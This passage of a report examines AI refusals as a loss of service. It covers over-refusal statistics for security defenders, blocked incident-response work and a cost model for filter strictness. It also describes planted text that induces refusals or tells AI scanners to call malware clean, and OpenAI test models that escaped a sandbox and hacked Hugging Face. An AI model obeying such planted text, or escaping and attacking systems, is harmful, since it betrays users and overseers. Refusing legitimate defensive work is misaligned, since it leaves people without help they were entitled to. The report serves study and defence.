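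Attackers can also deny service without causing a refusal. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed in *From Shield to Target* that planted text can make a guard model reason for so long that the agent waiting for its verdict stalls.

### False alarms that stop a robot

A robot's equivalent of refusing is to stop working. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, simulated a household robot whose controlling model receives a picture of the room and a transcript of nearby sounds. The attacker plays short false safety alerts within range of the microphone and doesn't need to know anything about the model. If the alert were true, the robot would be right to stop.

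The researchers tested four models with seven sets of standing instructions: a baseline that tells the model to trust the audio, and six defences. They measured how often the robot stopped and how often it was disrupted in any way, which includes stopping, calling a person needlessly, and acknowledging the alert instead of getting on with the task. The results below are for the baseline and for a defence that tells the model to treat all audio as unreliable.

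| Model | Stopped, baseline | Disrupted, baseline | Stopped, audio distrusted | Disrupted, audio distrusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71% | 77% | 5% | 5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 70% | 70% | 2% | 27% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 45% | 45% | 30% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 84% | 96% | 10% | 98% |

These figures come from the five most effective of 15 alerts, so they apply to an attacker who already knows which alerts work. Most of the other ten had little effect.

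Steinberg and Gal conclude that defences change the form of the disruption without removing it. With Qwen, for example, the defence cut stops from 84 to 10 percent, which would look like a success if only stops were counted. But in 88 percent of trials, Qwen acknowledged the alert instead of producing the next step of its task.

But much of Qwen's disruption came from the defence itself. The false alerts added only about 32 percentage points to the rate without an attack, so the robot was already failing to advance its task in well over half of the trials. The conclusion doesn't fit Gemini, whose total disruption fell from 77 to 5 percent. GPT-5 Nano improved just as much under another defence, an instruction to wait for several alerts within a few seconds.

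Gemini improved under this defence, but a robot that ignores its microphone also ignores people warning it about a real danger. By the researchers' measure, all four models kept less than 7 percent of their response to genuine hazards. A transcript of a true alarm can be identical to a transcript of a false one, so Steinberg and Gal recommend checks outside the language model, such as verifying who is speaking.

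They also ran the attack on a version of Qwen with parameters altered to remove its safety training. Across all the alerts and defences, this version stopped 14.5 percent of the time, compared with 13.8 percent for the ordinary version. In this model, the weakness seems to come from a general tendency to follow plausible instructions rather than from safety training. The blocker and TabooRAG studies suggest that induced refusals are a side effect of safety training. This result, though from only one model, is a reason to doubt that they always are.

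### Comparing the experiments

The success rates in these studies answer different questions, because the attackers had different powers and the researchers counted different things.

| Study | What the attacker can do | Newest models attacked | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafran and colleagues | Plant and edit one document, and question the system freely | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | A question the system used to answer gets no answer |
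| Li and colleagues | Plant one document, without querying the system | GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | The model refuses or abstains on a question it used to answer |
| Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues | Plant one document, and question the system freely | Mainly Llama-2 and Mistral-7B | The reply scores between 2.0 and 3.5 for utility |
| Zhang, Xiong and Mao | Alter the prompt template or the training data | GPT-4o | The safeguard rejects a harmless request |
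| Steinberg and Gal | Play sounds near the robot | Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Nano | The robot stops, or fails to advance its task |

More access to a model doesn't always make an attack stronger. Against the guard models, an attacker with full access got 98.8 percent of requests blocked, compared with 0.7 percent using text developed on a different model. But TabooRAG gave its attacker less access than the blocker trials did, and its attack succeeded more often on newer models. This is likely because gibberish exploits the peculiarities of one model, so it needs close access and often fails on others, while a false warning in plain language depends on its meaning, which any capable model can understand.

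The same difference may explain why newer models resisted some attacks but not others. GPT-5.2 was much harder than Llama-3-8B to block with gibberish, but easier to block with TabooRAG on all three datasets. Better models may therefore not solve the problem by themselves. These percentages may also not hold for the best models now on sale, since none of the five studies tested Claude Fable 5.2 or any GPT-6 model.

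The definition of a successful attack can matter as much as the choice of model. Qwen's robot looks well defended if success means a stop, but almost useless if it means any disruption. DEJA caused almost no refusals by one measure and soft failures on most questions by another. Averaging the five studies' results would therefore be meaningless.

The attacks also differ in how much of a service they affect. A blocker or a TabooRAG document targets one question, so an attacker with a success rate of 70 percent can suppress 70 percent of the answers they target, using one document for each attempt. Other users may notice nothing. One DEJA document often affected three to five related questions. A corrupted prompt template affects every request that the victim sends, and a guard model whose training was poisoned could refuse the requests of everyone who relies on it.

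## Refusals that blocked security work

People who defend computer systems have to handle attackers' material, and an analyst studying malware may want a language model to read it too. Security work is therefore a natural place to look for lost service outside the laboratory. Nobody set out to cause a refusal in the two best-documented cases, one at a student competition and the other at a company under attack. But malware authors have deliberately planted text in their files to make AI scanners refuse, and a published test code once let outsiders easily stop Claude from replying.

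### Student defenders at a competition

In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Scale AI studied requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. They analysed 2,390 conversations, each with one request and one reply from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o or Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. All three models date from 2024 and their developers have since replaced them, so the refusal rates are for an earlier generation.

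The models refused 291 requests, or 12.2 percent. Claude refused 19.5 percent, GPT-4o 10.2 percent and Llama 6.6 percent. The researchers compared requests that contained any of 11 words common in descriptions of attacks, such as "exploit" and "payload", with requests that contained none. They made a similar comparison for statements of authorisation, such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defenders). The last column below gives the approximate number of requests, calculated from the published percentages.

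| Requests | Refused | Implied number |
|---|---|---|
| With a listed security word | 30.5% | 118 |
| Without one | 11.2% | 2,272 |
| With a statement of authorisation | 21.8% | 100–150 |
| Without one | 11.6% | 2,250 |
| With both a security word and authorisation | 50.0% | 10 |
| With a security word but no authorisation | 28.7% | 108 |

The first two rows give the study's main result, that the models refused requests with security words 2.72 times as often as requests without them. Campbell and colleagues call the other requests "semantically equivalent", but they sorted requests by vocabulary rather than pairing each one with a neutral version of itself. A student who writes "exploit" is often asking for something different from a student who doesn't, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the word from the effect of the task.

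The words also account for few of the refusals, since about 255 of the 291 refused requests contained none of them. The researchers trained classifiers to predict refusals. One given only the listed words and the statements of authorisation scored 0.57, where guessing would score 0.5, while one given an embedding of the whole request scored 0.83. The researchers infer that the models react to a request's general resemblance to harmful ones and not to its purpose. The scores do suggest that the subject of a request matters more than any single word. But the researchers didn't measure how close the requests were to harmful ones, and they leave open what the line between refused and answered requests represents.

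### How the researchers recognised a refusal

Campbell and colleagues searched each reply for set phrases, as Ding and colleagues had done. Some are ordinary refusals, such as "I'm unable to", and others are warnings, including "could be used for" and "potentially malicious". A full and helpful analysis of a suspicious file might easily contain either warning, and the search would count it as a refusal. This error would be most common in replies about malware and attacks, where the study found high refusal rates.

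Three of the researchers checked 200 replies by hand. The phrase search had marked 100 of them as refusals. The researchers marked 70 by majority vote, and their labels matched those from the search on 160 replies. This implies that they confirmed 65 of the 100 marked replies and found 5 refusals among the 100 unmarked ones. The researchers conclude that their published refusal rates are upper bounds.

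The overall refusal rate of 12.2 percent may be about right, even though the search misclassified some replies. If the 200 replies were typical, about 189 of the 291 counted refusals were real and the rest, about a third, were false alarms. The search would also have missed about 105 refusals, because unmarked replies outnumber marked ones by about seven to one in the full collection and even a small share of missed refusals adds up. These errors nearly cancel out in the total. The differences between groups are less reliable because they depend on the errors being spread evenly across groups.

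The models refused 43.8 percent of requests for system hardening, which means configuring a system to resist attack, and 34.3 percent for malware analysis. The rates were lower for vulnerability assessment (22.7 percent) and incident response (18.9 percent), and the models refused no requests for log analysis. Campbell and colleagues attribute the pattern to the attack-like language that some tasks require. That fits malware analysis, but system hardening had the highest refusal rate even though it should need less of that language than most security tasks. The researchers also assigned requests to tasks by keyword, using the first match on their list, so a request to harden a server against malware would count as malware analysis.

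### Stating authorisation

The finding about authorisation is surprising, since a defender would expect an explanation to help. Campbell and colleagues suggest that a justification may mark a request as sensitive, or that models have learned to associate claims of authorisation with jailbreaks. Such claims warrant some distrust, because anyone can type "I'm authorised". According to *Use of Chinese AI to stop rogue OpenAI agent sparks concerns* (2026), attackers in recent breaches tricked models by presenting the tasks as legitimate defence work.

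Another possible explanation is that students mentioned their authorisation mainly when asking for something that sounded bad. To test this, the researchers had a language model rewrite the refused requests, removing the mention of authorisation but keeping the technical content. The refusal rate for the requests that had mentioned authorisation fell from 21.8 to 13.7 percent, a difference of about ten replies.

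The paper reports no control for chance in its only before-and-after test. Models sometimes answer on a second attempt what they refused on the first, and if the researchers rewrote only refused requests, the refusal rate could fall but not rise. Sending the original wording again would have shown how much of the fall was chance. In the paper's one worked example, a student wants a tool that tries default passwords on every web application in a network. Llama refused the original request, which mentions a competition try-out and training "our cyber athletes", but answered the rewritten version, which mentions a cybersecurity challenge and improving "our skills". The rewritten version still claims a good purpose, so it is hard to say what changed Llama's response.

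The most dramatic figure, a 50 percent refusal rate for requests with both a security word and a statement of authorisation, is based on about ten requests. The evidence is enough to conclude that telling these models about one's authorisation didn't reliably reduce refusals, but it only weakly suggests that doing so increased them.

In *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, a summary for Scale AI, Campbell (2026) adds that the models seemed somewhat more willing to help when a student described damage already under way. The effect disappeared when the request included attack vocabulary or a claim of authorisation.

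Campbell and colleagues count every refusal as a denial of legitimate help, which probably overstates the loss of availability. All the students were taking part in a sanctioned event, but the organisers' permission to use a password-guessing tool doesn't mean a model provider promised to write one, and a provider might openly exclude such tools. Campbell and colleagues didn't check the requests against the providers' policies.

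The study also doesn't show how much the refusals hurt the teams. The researchers describe a plan to compare each team's refusal rate with its competition score, but they report no result. They argue that the harm would be greater for an autonomous defensive agent, which might fail silently where a person would rephrase the question. That is plausible for a badly designed agent, but a designer can program an agent to retry or call a person, and the study tested only single requests.

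### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face, which runs a large public platform for sharing AI models and datasets, met the same problem while under attack in July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intrusion that an autonomous system of AI agents carried out from start to finish. A malicious dataset exploited flaws in the software that processes uploads and ran the intruder's code on one of the company's machines. From there the agents collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters of machines over a weekend.

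The log of the intruder's activity contained more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face wanted its own AI agents to read all of it, reconstruct the order of events, list the credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoy activity. It first tried leading models through their providers' commercial interfaces. This required submitting many real attack commands, exploit payloads, and traces of the channels the intruder used to control its programs. The providers' guardrails blocked these requests because, according to Hugging Face, the guardrails couldn't distinguish an incident responder from an attacker.

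Hugging Face then ran the analysis on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run it. Hugging Face used its own machines, so the attacker's data and the stolen credentials never left the company. The company reports finishing in hours what would usually have taken days.

The first disclosure didn't name the models that had refused. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that the company's technical account of 27 July identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. According to that account, the models "refused a large part of that work", which is a little milder than the first disclosure's statement that the attempt "did not work". Forlini's article includes no response from Anthropic. It is also unclear how many of the refusals came from the models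 themselves and how many from the filters around them. Fable 5's filters were strict at the time, which Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* attributes to the hacking ability the model shares with Claude Mythos.

Campbell and colleagues had found no refusals for log analysis, which is what Hugging Face was trying to do. The logs may explain the difference, because a student's question about how to search a log contains little that looks dangerous, while a log of a real intrusion is full of working attack commands. A test of short security questions can therefore miss the refusals that matter most to someone who has to paste in evidence from an attack.

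Reading the record of a break-in to one's own systems is clearly defensive security work. Unless the provider's policy openly excluded such material, blocking this work was a loss of availability. The loss was a reliability fault rather than an attack, because nothing suggests the intruder wrote its commands to provoke refusals.

The practical harm is harder to establish. Hugging Face doesn't report how long the blocked attempts took, or whether the intruder still had access during them. It had the expertise and hardware to run a large model itself and completed the analysis quickly. Hugging Face lost some time at a bad moment, but there is no evidence that the refusals let the intruder do more damage. A smaller company without its own hardware might have lost much more. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, points out that a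 US ban on Chinese models would have taken away the model Hugging Face turned to, although the company might have found another open-weight model.

Most of this evidence comes from Hugging Face, which has a commercial interest in open models. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, told Forlini (2026) in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that defenders in the middle of an incident can't have their tools refusing to examine malicious payloads. The company was more restrained in its written disclosure. It advised defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines before an incident, but added, "This is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models." David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, used the same incident to argue that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without difficulty.

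### Where the intruder came from

Hugging Face had wrongly guessed that the intruder's agents ran on a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open-weight one. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability on a benchmark called ExploitGym, and had deliberately reduced their tendency to refuse such work and turned off its usual filters. The models escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the benchmark's answers.

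OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never meant to release. The publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. OpenAI did not connect the activity to Hugging Face until 20 July, so Hugging Face had to do its first analysis without help from the company whose models had attacked it.

OpenAI's account supports Hugging Face's caution about drawing the wrong lesson. The attacking models were running without the safeguards applied to customers, and OpenAI concludes in its technical report that its production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. That is the company's own judgement after the event, but if it is right, safeguards like those that obstructed the defender could also have exposed the attacker. Sacks's argument is based only on the obstruction. OpenAI later admitted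 Hugging Face to its programme that gives vetted defenders wider access.

### Decoy text in malware

An attacker who knows that dangerous-looking text can stop a model might add some on purpose. Researchers at the security company ESET found such an attempt in a script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned hacking group, used early in an attack on a target in Ukraine. The script was meant to download and install further malware. It also included a comment, which is text that a computer ignores when it runs a program. The comment contained a request that language models are known to decline and that was unrelated to the script's purpose.

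ESET believes that the authors wanted an AI scanner to refuse before it reached the malicious code. It also describes related tricks in packages of shared code that programmers download:

- The security company Socket found packages with invented system instructions and text likely to trigger a model's policies, placed ahead of the malicious part.
- StepSecurity, looking at the same campaign, found text telling any model that read the file to ignore the malicious code and report the package as clean.
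- Another package repeated a stock phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently to fill up the amount of text that a model can read at once.

Only the first resembles the script ESET found. The second is meant to produce a false verdict, which is a failure of integrity, and the third is meant to exhaust the scanner's capacity.

These finds are good evidence that attackers are trying to induce refusals, but not that the attempts succeed. ESET doesn't report that any scanner refused to examine the script, or that the target used an AI scanner at all. Hugging Face's experience makes success more plausible, because its providers blocked real attack material that nobody had designed to cause a refusal. The laboratory attacks on guard models also make it more plausible. But a scanner's developer can choose a model and instructions suited to reading hostile files, so a method that stops a general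 assistant might not stop such a scanner.

A decoy that triggers a refusal gets malware through only if the system fails open, treating a missing verdict as a pass. If the system fails closed, a flood of decoys could still delay legitimate software. ESET recommends running further checks when a model returns no output, and not letting any single model declare code safe on its own. A decoy could also help defenders spot malware, since ordinary scripts have little reason to contain one.

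A decoy also causes a different harm from the one in the blocker experiments, where the attacker only wanted to keep an answer from the user. With a decoy, the attacker uses the refusal to get malware past a scanner, so a scanner that refuses to look at the file has failed at a safety task. A benchmark that scored the refusal as a safe response would give credit for missing malware.

### A test string that stopped Claude

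Anthropic once published a fixed string of characters that made its API return a refusal every time. The string was meant to let programmers check, without writing a harmful request, that their software could handle a classifier stopping a reply partway through.

Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, explains that the string worked anywhere in the text the model received, so an outside attacker could put it in a support ticket, a web page, an error log or a document that a RAG system might fetch. Unlike the blockers in the laboratory experiments, it did not need to be tailored to the question or the model.

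One occurrence could also disable a whole conversation. Models don't remember earlier messages by themselves, so a chat application usually sends the stored conversation again with each new message. The failure would go like this:

1. A user asks an assistant to summarise a ticket that contains the string.
2. The interface returns a refusal, and the application stores the ticket as part of the conversation.
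3. The user asks an unrelated question. The application sends the whole conversation, including the ticket, and the interface refuses again.
4. Every later message fails in the same way until the application removes the ticket or starts a new conversation.

The user has no obvious way to discover the cause, since the later questions are harmless and the refusals contain no explanation. In a shared conversation, one participant could cut off everyone else. Frichette also describes a subtler use, in which a customer adds the string to their own material to stop an automated compliance check from examining it. The refusal would then benefit the person the check was meant to catch, as it does with the decoys in malware.

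Frichette calls this a risk in how companies built applications around Claude, not a vulnerability in Claude. That is fair about the persistence, because applications could detect the refusal marker and drop the offending text, as Anthropic recommended. They could also filter out the string before it reached the model. But the string was a feature of Anthropic's interface, and applications were exposed to it even if their developers didn't know it existed.

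The evidence here is almost the reverse of the evidence about decoys. The string could certainly cause a refusal. That was its documented function, and Frichette demonstrated it with a file that Claude stopped processing. Frichette's page also mentions a sighting of the technique in malware, but it doesn't report whether the string stopped anyone's analysis or how many services lost replies because of it. By May 2026 Anthropic had changed the interface so that the string no longer caused the refusal.

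That change removed one reliable trigger, but applications still store and resend conversations, so any other text that a filter consistently blocks could cause the same persistent failures. An incident responder who pastes a real exploit into a long conversation may have later questions fail too, even without an attacker.

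## Weighing wrongful refusals against harmful answers

Anthropic could disable its test string without weakening any protection, because the string existed only for testing. Most causes of wrongful refusal are harder to remove, because the filters behind them also stop some harmful answers. Loosening a filter usually reduces wrongful refusals but lets through more harmful answers, so developers have to decide how many wrongful refusals they will accept to prevent one harmful answer.

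### The case for accepting wrongful refusals

A harmful answer can do far more damage than a wrongful refusal. A student who can't get an answer about cell biology loses a few minutes rephrasing the question, trying another model or opening a textbook. Someone who gets real help with a biological weapon could kill a great many people, and correcting the model afterward wouldn't undo those deaths.

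A developer can also start strict and loosen later. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked, because misuse "could potentially be catastrophic". It narrowed the block two months later. Anthropic estimated that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. On this view, biologists temporarily lost some service so that other users could get the model sooner.

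A more precise filter is hard to build because dangerous and beneficial biology can look the same. Makers of live vaccines grow the pathogen they want to protect people against, and scientists developed the blood pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom. A hostile laboratory can describe its work in the same terms.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) justifies the safety margin in its filters by arguing that some wrongful refusals also act as a buffer. Many jailbreaks shift a filter's assessment of a request only slightly. A filter with a wide margin blocks some harmless requests as well as dangerous ones, so a slight shift lets through a harmless request instead of a dangerous one.

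Being too permissive can also reduce availability. After the US government learned in June 2026 that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards, it placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 didn't return until 1 July, almost three weeks later.

### The case against

Even a low rate of wrongful refusals adds up over many requests. If a filter wrongly blocks 1 legitimate request in 1,000, and the errors are independent, a programmer who sends 50 requests in a session has about a 5 percent chance of at least one block. An automated agent working overnight might stop at the first one. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, told Axios (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026) that his users wanted to rely less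 on Claude partly because of such interventions. If they move to a model with weaker safeguards, the original filter can no longer block their harmful requests.

The refusals also most affect people whose legitimate work resembles misuse, such as the student defenders and Hugging Face's incident responders. Anthropic classes log analysis, incident response and the study of malware as benign in its list of what Fable 5's cybersecurity filters should block, and says any blocks on them are likely to be false positives. If those filters stopped Hugging Face's investigation, they blocked work that Anthropic meant to allow.

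Anthropic warns programmers that Sonnet 4.5's filters for weapons of mass destruction can react to git commit hashes, the strings of letters and digits that identify versions of a program, because the hashes superficially resemble a cipher.

A refusal can do serious harm when time is short. A parent asking whether a cleaning product their child has swallowed is poisonous may not have time to rephrase the question. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, makes a similar argument about live intrusions, where each refusal sends an analyst back to working by hand. Attackers, meanwhile, can choose models that don't refuse. The group's article doesn't measure the time lost, and Cisco has a commercial interest in security, but the argument doesn't depend on either.

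Blocking an answer also prevents little harm if an attacker can easily get it elsewhere. When Anthropic examined Amazon's report, every other model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but flags more benign requests during routine coding and debugging. Judged only by the danger of those answers, this was a poor trade, but it may still have been worthwhile if it helped get the export controls lifted.

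### Calculating the flip point

Both cases make assumptions about how common harmful requests are, how often the system errs and what each error costs. A simple formula combines them. Let

- p be the share of requests that are harmful,
- m be the miss rate, the share of harmful requests that the system answers,
- w be the wrongful refusal rate,
- D be the average damage from a harmful answer, and
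- R be the average cost of a wrongful refusal.

The expected cost per request is then

cost = p × m × D + (1 − p) × w × R

Now compare a strict system with a lenient one. The strict system misses fewer harmful requests but wrongly refuses more legitimate ones. It has the lower expected cost when the damage it prevents is greater than the cost of its extra refusals:

p × (m_lenient − m_strict) × D > (1 − p) × (w_strict − w_lenient) × R

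Dividing both sides by R and by p × (m_lenient − m_strict) gives

D / R > [(1 − p) × (w_strict − w_lenient)] / [p × (m_lenient − m_strict)]

The right-hand side, called the flip point, is the number of extra wrongful refusals the strict system makes for each additional harmful answer it prevents. If one harmful answer is worse than that many wrongful refusals, the strict system is better. If it is less bad, the lenient system is better. When one system makes fewer errors of both kinds, there is no flip point, because that system is better however the errors are weighted.

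### When harmful requests are rare

Suppose that 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, and that a filter catches 95 percent of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the rest. Out of a million requests, the filter would do the following:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| **Legitimate** | 4,995 | 994,005 | 999,000 |

The filter classifies almost every request correctly, but only 950 of the 5,945 requests it flags, or about 16 percent, are harmful. The other 4,995 are harmless requests that it wrongly blocks.

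The filter is still better than having no filter if a harmful answer does more damage than about five wrongful refusals (the flip point is 4,995 / 950, or about 5.3). Most people would accept that a harmful answer about weapons does that much damage, though perhaps not an answer containing mild profanity.

Making the filter stricter is harder to justify. Suppose a new setting catches 99 percent of harmful requests but wrongly flags 3 percent of legitimate ones. It prevents 40 more harmful answers and adds 24,975 wrongful refusals, so the flip point for the change is about 624. A developer who compared the new setting only with having no filter would calculate a flip point of about 30 and miss how many wrongful refusals the last step adds for each harmful answer it prevents.

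Whether the last step is worthwhile depends on numbers that nobody knows well. If a wrongful refusal costs $2 and one harmful answer in a million leads to a disaster costing $1 billion, then a harmful answer costs $1,000 on average, or 500 times as much as a refusal. At that ratio, the first filter is worth having but the stricter setting isn't. If the chance of disaster is instead one in 100,000, the ratio is 5,000 and the stricter setting is clearly worthwhile. The formula can't settle the dispute, but it shows that each side has to defend its estimate of the chance of disaster.

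The base-rate argument comes from older work on detecting computer intrusions. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), imagined a small computer installation that produced a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2 percent would be real. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate limits such a detector's usefulness far more than the detection rate does.

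His main worry was that security staff would learn to ignore the alarms. A filter that blocks requests automatically doesn't learn to ignore them, so its false alarms instead leave users with harmless requests refused. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the dilemma for security staff: acting on every alarm is expensive, but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. One way to avoid this is to have an alarm trigger a second check before any action is taken, as some newer filters do.

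### What an average cost leaves out

R is an average, so it is a fair guide only if refusals occur more or less at random. An attacker who can cause refusals will choose the ones that do the most damage.

Suppose a hospital's assistant receives 10,000 legitimate requests. Refusing any one of 9,999 of them would cost $1, and refusing the other, an urgent question about a drug, would cost $50,000. The average is about $6 per request, so ten random refusals have an expected cost of about $60. An attacker who causes one more refusal, of the urgent question, adds $50,000 to the cost but raises the wrongful refusal rate only from 0.10 to 0.11 percent.

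According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the company's classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and material from connected services, so content the user never typed can trigger a switch to a weaker model. Checking all this material is a sensible protection against hidden instructions, but an outsider might exploit it to degrade someone else's service.

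The miss rate has a similar problem. If a filter catches 95 percent of harmful requests, an attacker who tries 20 independent versions of a request has about a 64 percent chance of getting at least one through. For either kind of attack, a developer needs to know the worst that a determined attacker could do, which an average over ordinary traffic doesn't measure.

A model's average refusal rate can hide unequal protection of different groups, even when nobody is attacking the model. For example, a model might refuse to insult one religion but insult another. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2026) compared how often models refused to write harmful content about different groups, and found that the rates varied with the targeted group's gender, sexual orientation, nationality and religion.

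These requests were harmful, so refusing them was correct, and the unevenness is in who is harmed when a model answers. Because the study compared the people the content was about, not the people asking, it doesn't establish that users from some groups lose more legitimate service. To check that, a tester would have to send the same benign requests on behalf of different users.

### More precise classifiers

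The most direct way to reduce the conflict is to build filters that make fewer errors of both kinds. Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers, a set of guard models, on artificial examples generated from written rules about what to allow. The version in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, in a random sample of 5,000 conversations on Claude.ai.

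Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a successor that works in two stages:

1. A linear probe, which is a simple calculation on the model's internal activity, scores every exchange as the model writes. It costs almost nothing to run.
2. If the score is high enough, a separate classifier examines the request and reply together. The system blocks the exchange only if the combined score from both stages is too high.

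The probe can raise many false alarms because each one sends a query to the second stage, which uses some computing power, rather than causing a refusal. In December 2025, Anthropic ran the system on real traffic to Sonnet 4.5 in a "shadow" test, alongside the live system and without affecting users. The probe passed about 5.5 percent of traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05 percent of queries, or 1 in 2,000.

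| System | Refusal rate on real traffic | Serious jailbreaks found per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| One classifier that reads request and reply together | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

The fall in refusal rate from 0.38 to 0.05 percent, which Cunningham and colleagues emphasise, overstates what the new design achieved, because the previous-generation system in their comparison had a rate of only 0.073 percent. The final system also refused slightly more than the two intermediate ones, but it used much less compute and appeared harder to jailbreak. However, the last figure in the table comes from a single serious jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts. At the previous generation's rate, testers would have found about four, so luck may explain some of the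 difference.

The 0.05 percent includes correct refusals, so the wrongful refusal rate across all traffic must be lower. It may be much higher for scientists. When the researchers set a probe and other classifiers to refuse the same share of general conversations, the probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than the others did. These classifiers also cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

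Fable 5's filters had a much wider scope. Anthropic's launch figure for switches, under 5 percent of sessions, isn't comparable with 0.05 percent of queries, because one session can contain many queries. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that by September 2026 users of its coding tool could expect about 60 percent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session than with Fable 5's earlier safeguards. Part of that reduction came from a policy change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities, which Fable 5 could not do. The reduction therefore only partly reflects how much better the filter distinguishes harmful requests from legitimate ones.

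### Safer answers in place of refusals

A model can also answer the safe part of a request. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to do this. The training penalises unsafe output in proportion to its severity and rewards the model for helping, either directly or by suggesting a safer alternative. The model might answer a question about a dangerous chemical with a general explanation but no usable instructions. Compared with OpenAI's earlier o3, GPT-5 was safer on dual-use prompts and much more helpful, and its remaining failures were less severe.

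In the formula, this can reduce D as well as both error rates. But a user with a legitimate need for the missing details may get a soft failure instead of a refusal. This kind of training also can't prevent refusals by a separate filter.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a more modest approach. It tries to make a model explain its refusals and offer constructive alternatives, without changing which requests the model refuses. That could reduce the harm from each wrongful refusal, but it isn't meant to make wrongful refusals rarer.

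### Verified access

If a request is safe from one person and dangerous from another, the developer can check who is asking. Anthropic has a Cyber Verification Program for defensive security work and a Life Sciences Verification Program for biologists. Vetted members get models with some filters relaxed. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected organisations access to its strongest cybersecurity models. In June 2026 it grew from about 50 organisations to roughly 200 in more than 15 countries, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*.

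Two hundred organisations account for a small share of the people who defend computers for a living. In September 2026, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, and the life sciences programme had just enrolled its first participants. Anthropic's help page says that Opus 5.5 isn't available through the cybersecurity programme, so membership doesn't cover every model. A company that first learns about these programmes during a break-in may not get approval in time. Students and independent researchers may find it harder than large firms do to prove that their work is legitimate. An intruder who steals a verified account also benefits from the relaxed filters.

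### Retrying on another model

Switching blocked requests to a weaker model, as Fable 5 does, still gives the user an answer while giving an attacker less help. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains how programmers can automate this switch within a single request. For about an hour after a switch, the system may send messages in that conversation straight to the weaker model to avoid a predictable repeat refusal.

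The arrangement has several gaps:

- Programmers have to turn it on, whereas Anthropic's own apps switch models by default.
- Some kinds of refusal have no recommended fallback, including those for requests that a model reveal its internal reasoning.
- If the weaker model is overloaded or the customer has reached its usage limit, the original refusal stands.
- Customers pay for some refusals. As of September 2026, Anthropic charged for biology refusals even when they came before any output, on the ground that few of them were false positives.

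Support for automatic fallback also depends on the platform. *Fallbacks*, a guide to the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, says that the software's automatic fallback setting has no effect on several cloud platforms or on requests sent in batches.

The weaker model may do the job less well. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on Agents' Last Exam, a test of AI agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8 percent of the tasks it handled itself, while Opus 4.8 passed 17.6 percent of the tasks diverted to it. The diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the others, so the gap is only a rough guide to what users lose. The combined score of 22.0 percent implies that the safeguards diverted about 15 percent of the tasks.

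### Judging the content of a request

Verified access depends on who the user is, and many models also react to what users say about their purpose. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) argue that a system should base its decision on the technical content of the request. They gave three leading models two versions of a request to search cloud storage for passwords, copy the files and erase the logs. The models refused the version with an openly malicious introduction and complied with the other, although the requested actions were identical.

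Their framework rates a request on five questions:

- How much of an attack would the answer complete?
- How much harm could that attack do?
- How much expertise does the answer supply?
- How much could it improve someone's defences?
- How often do legitimate users ask for such things?

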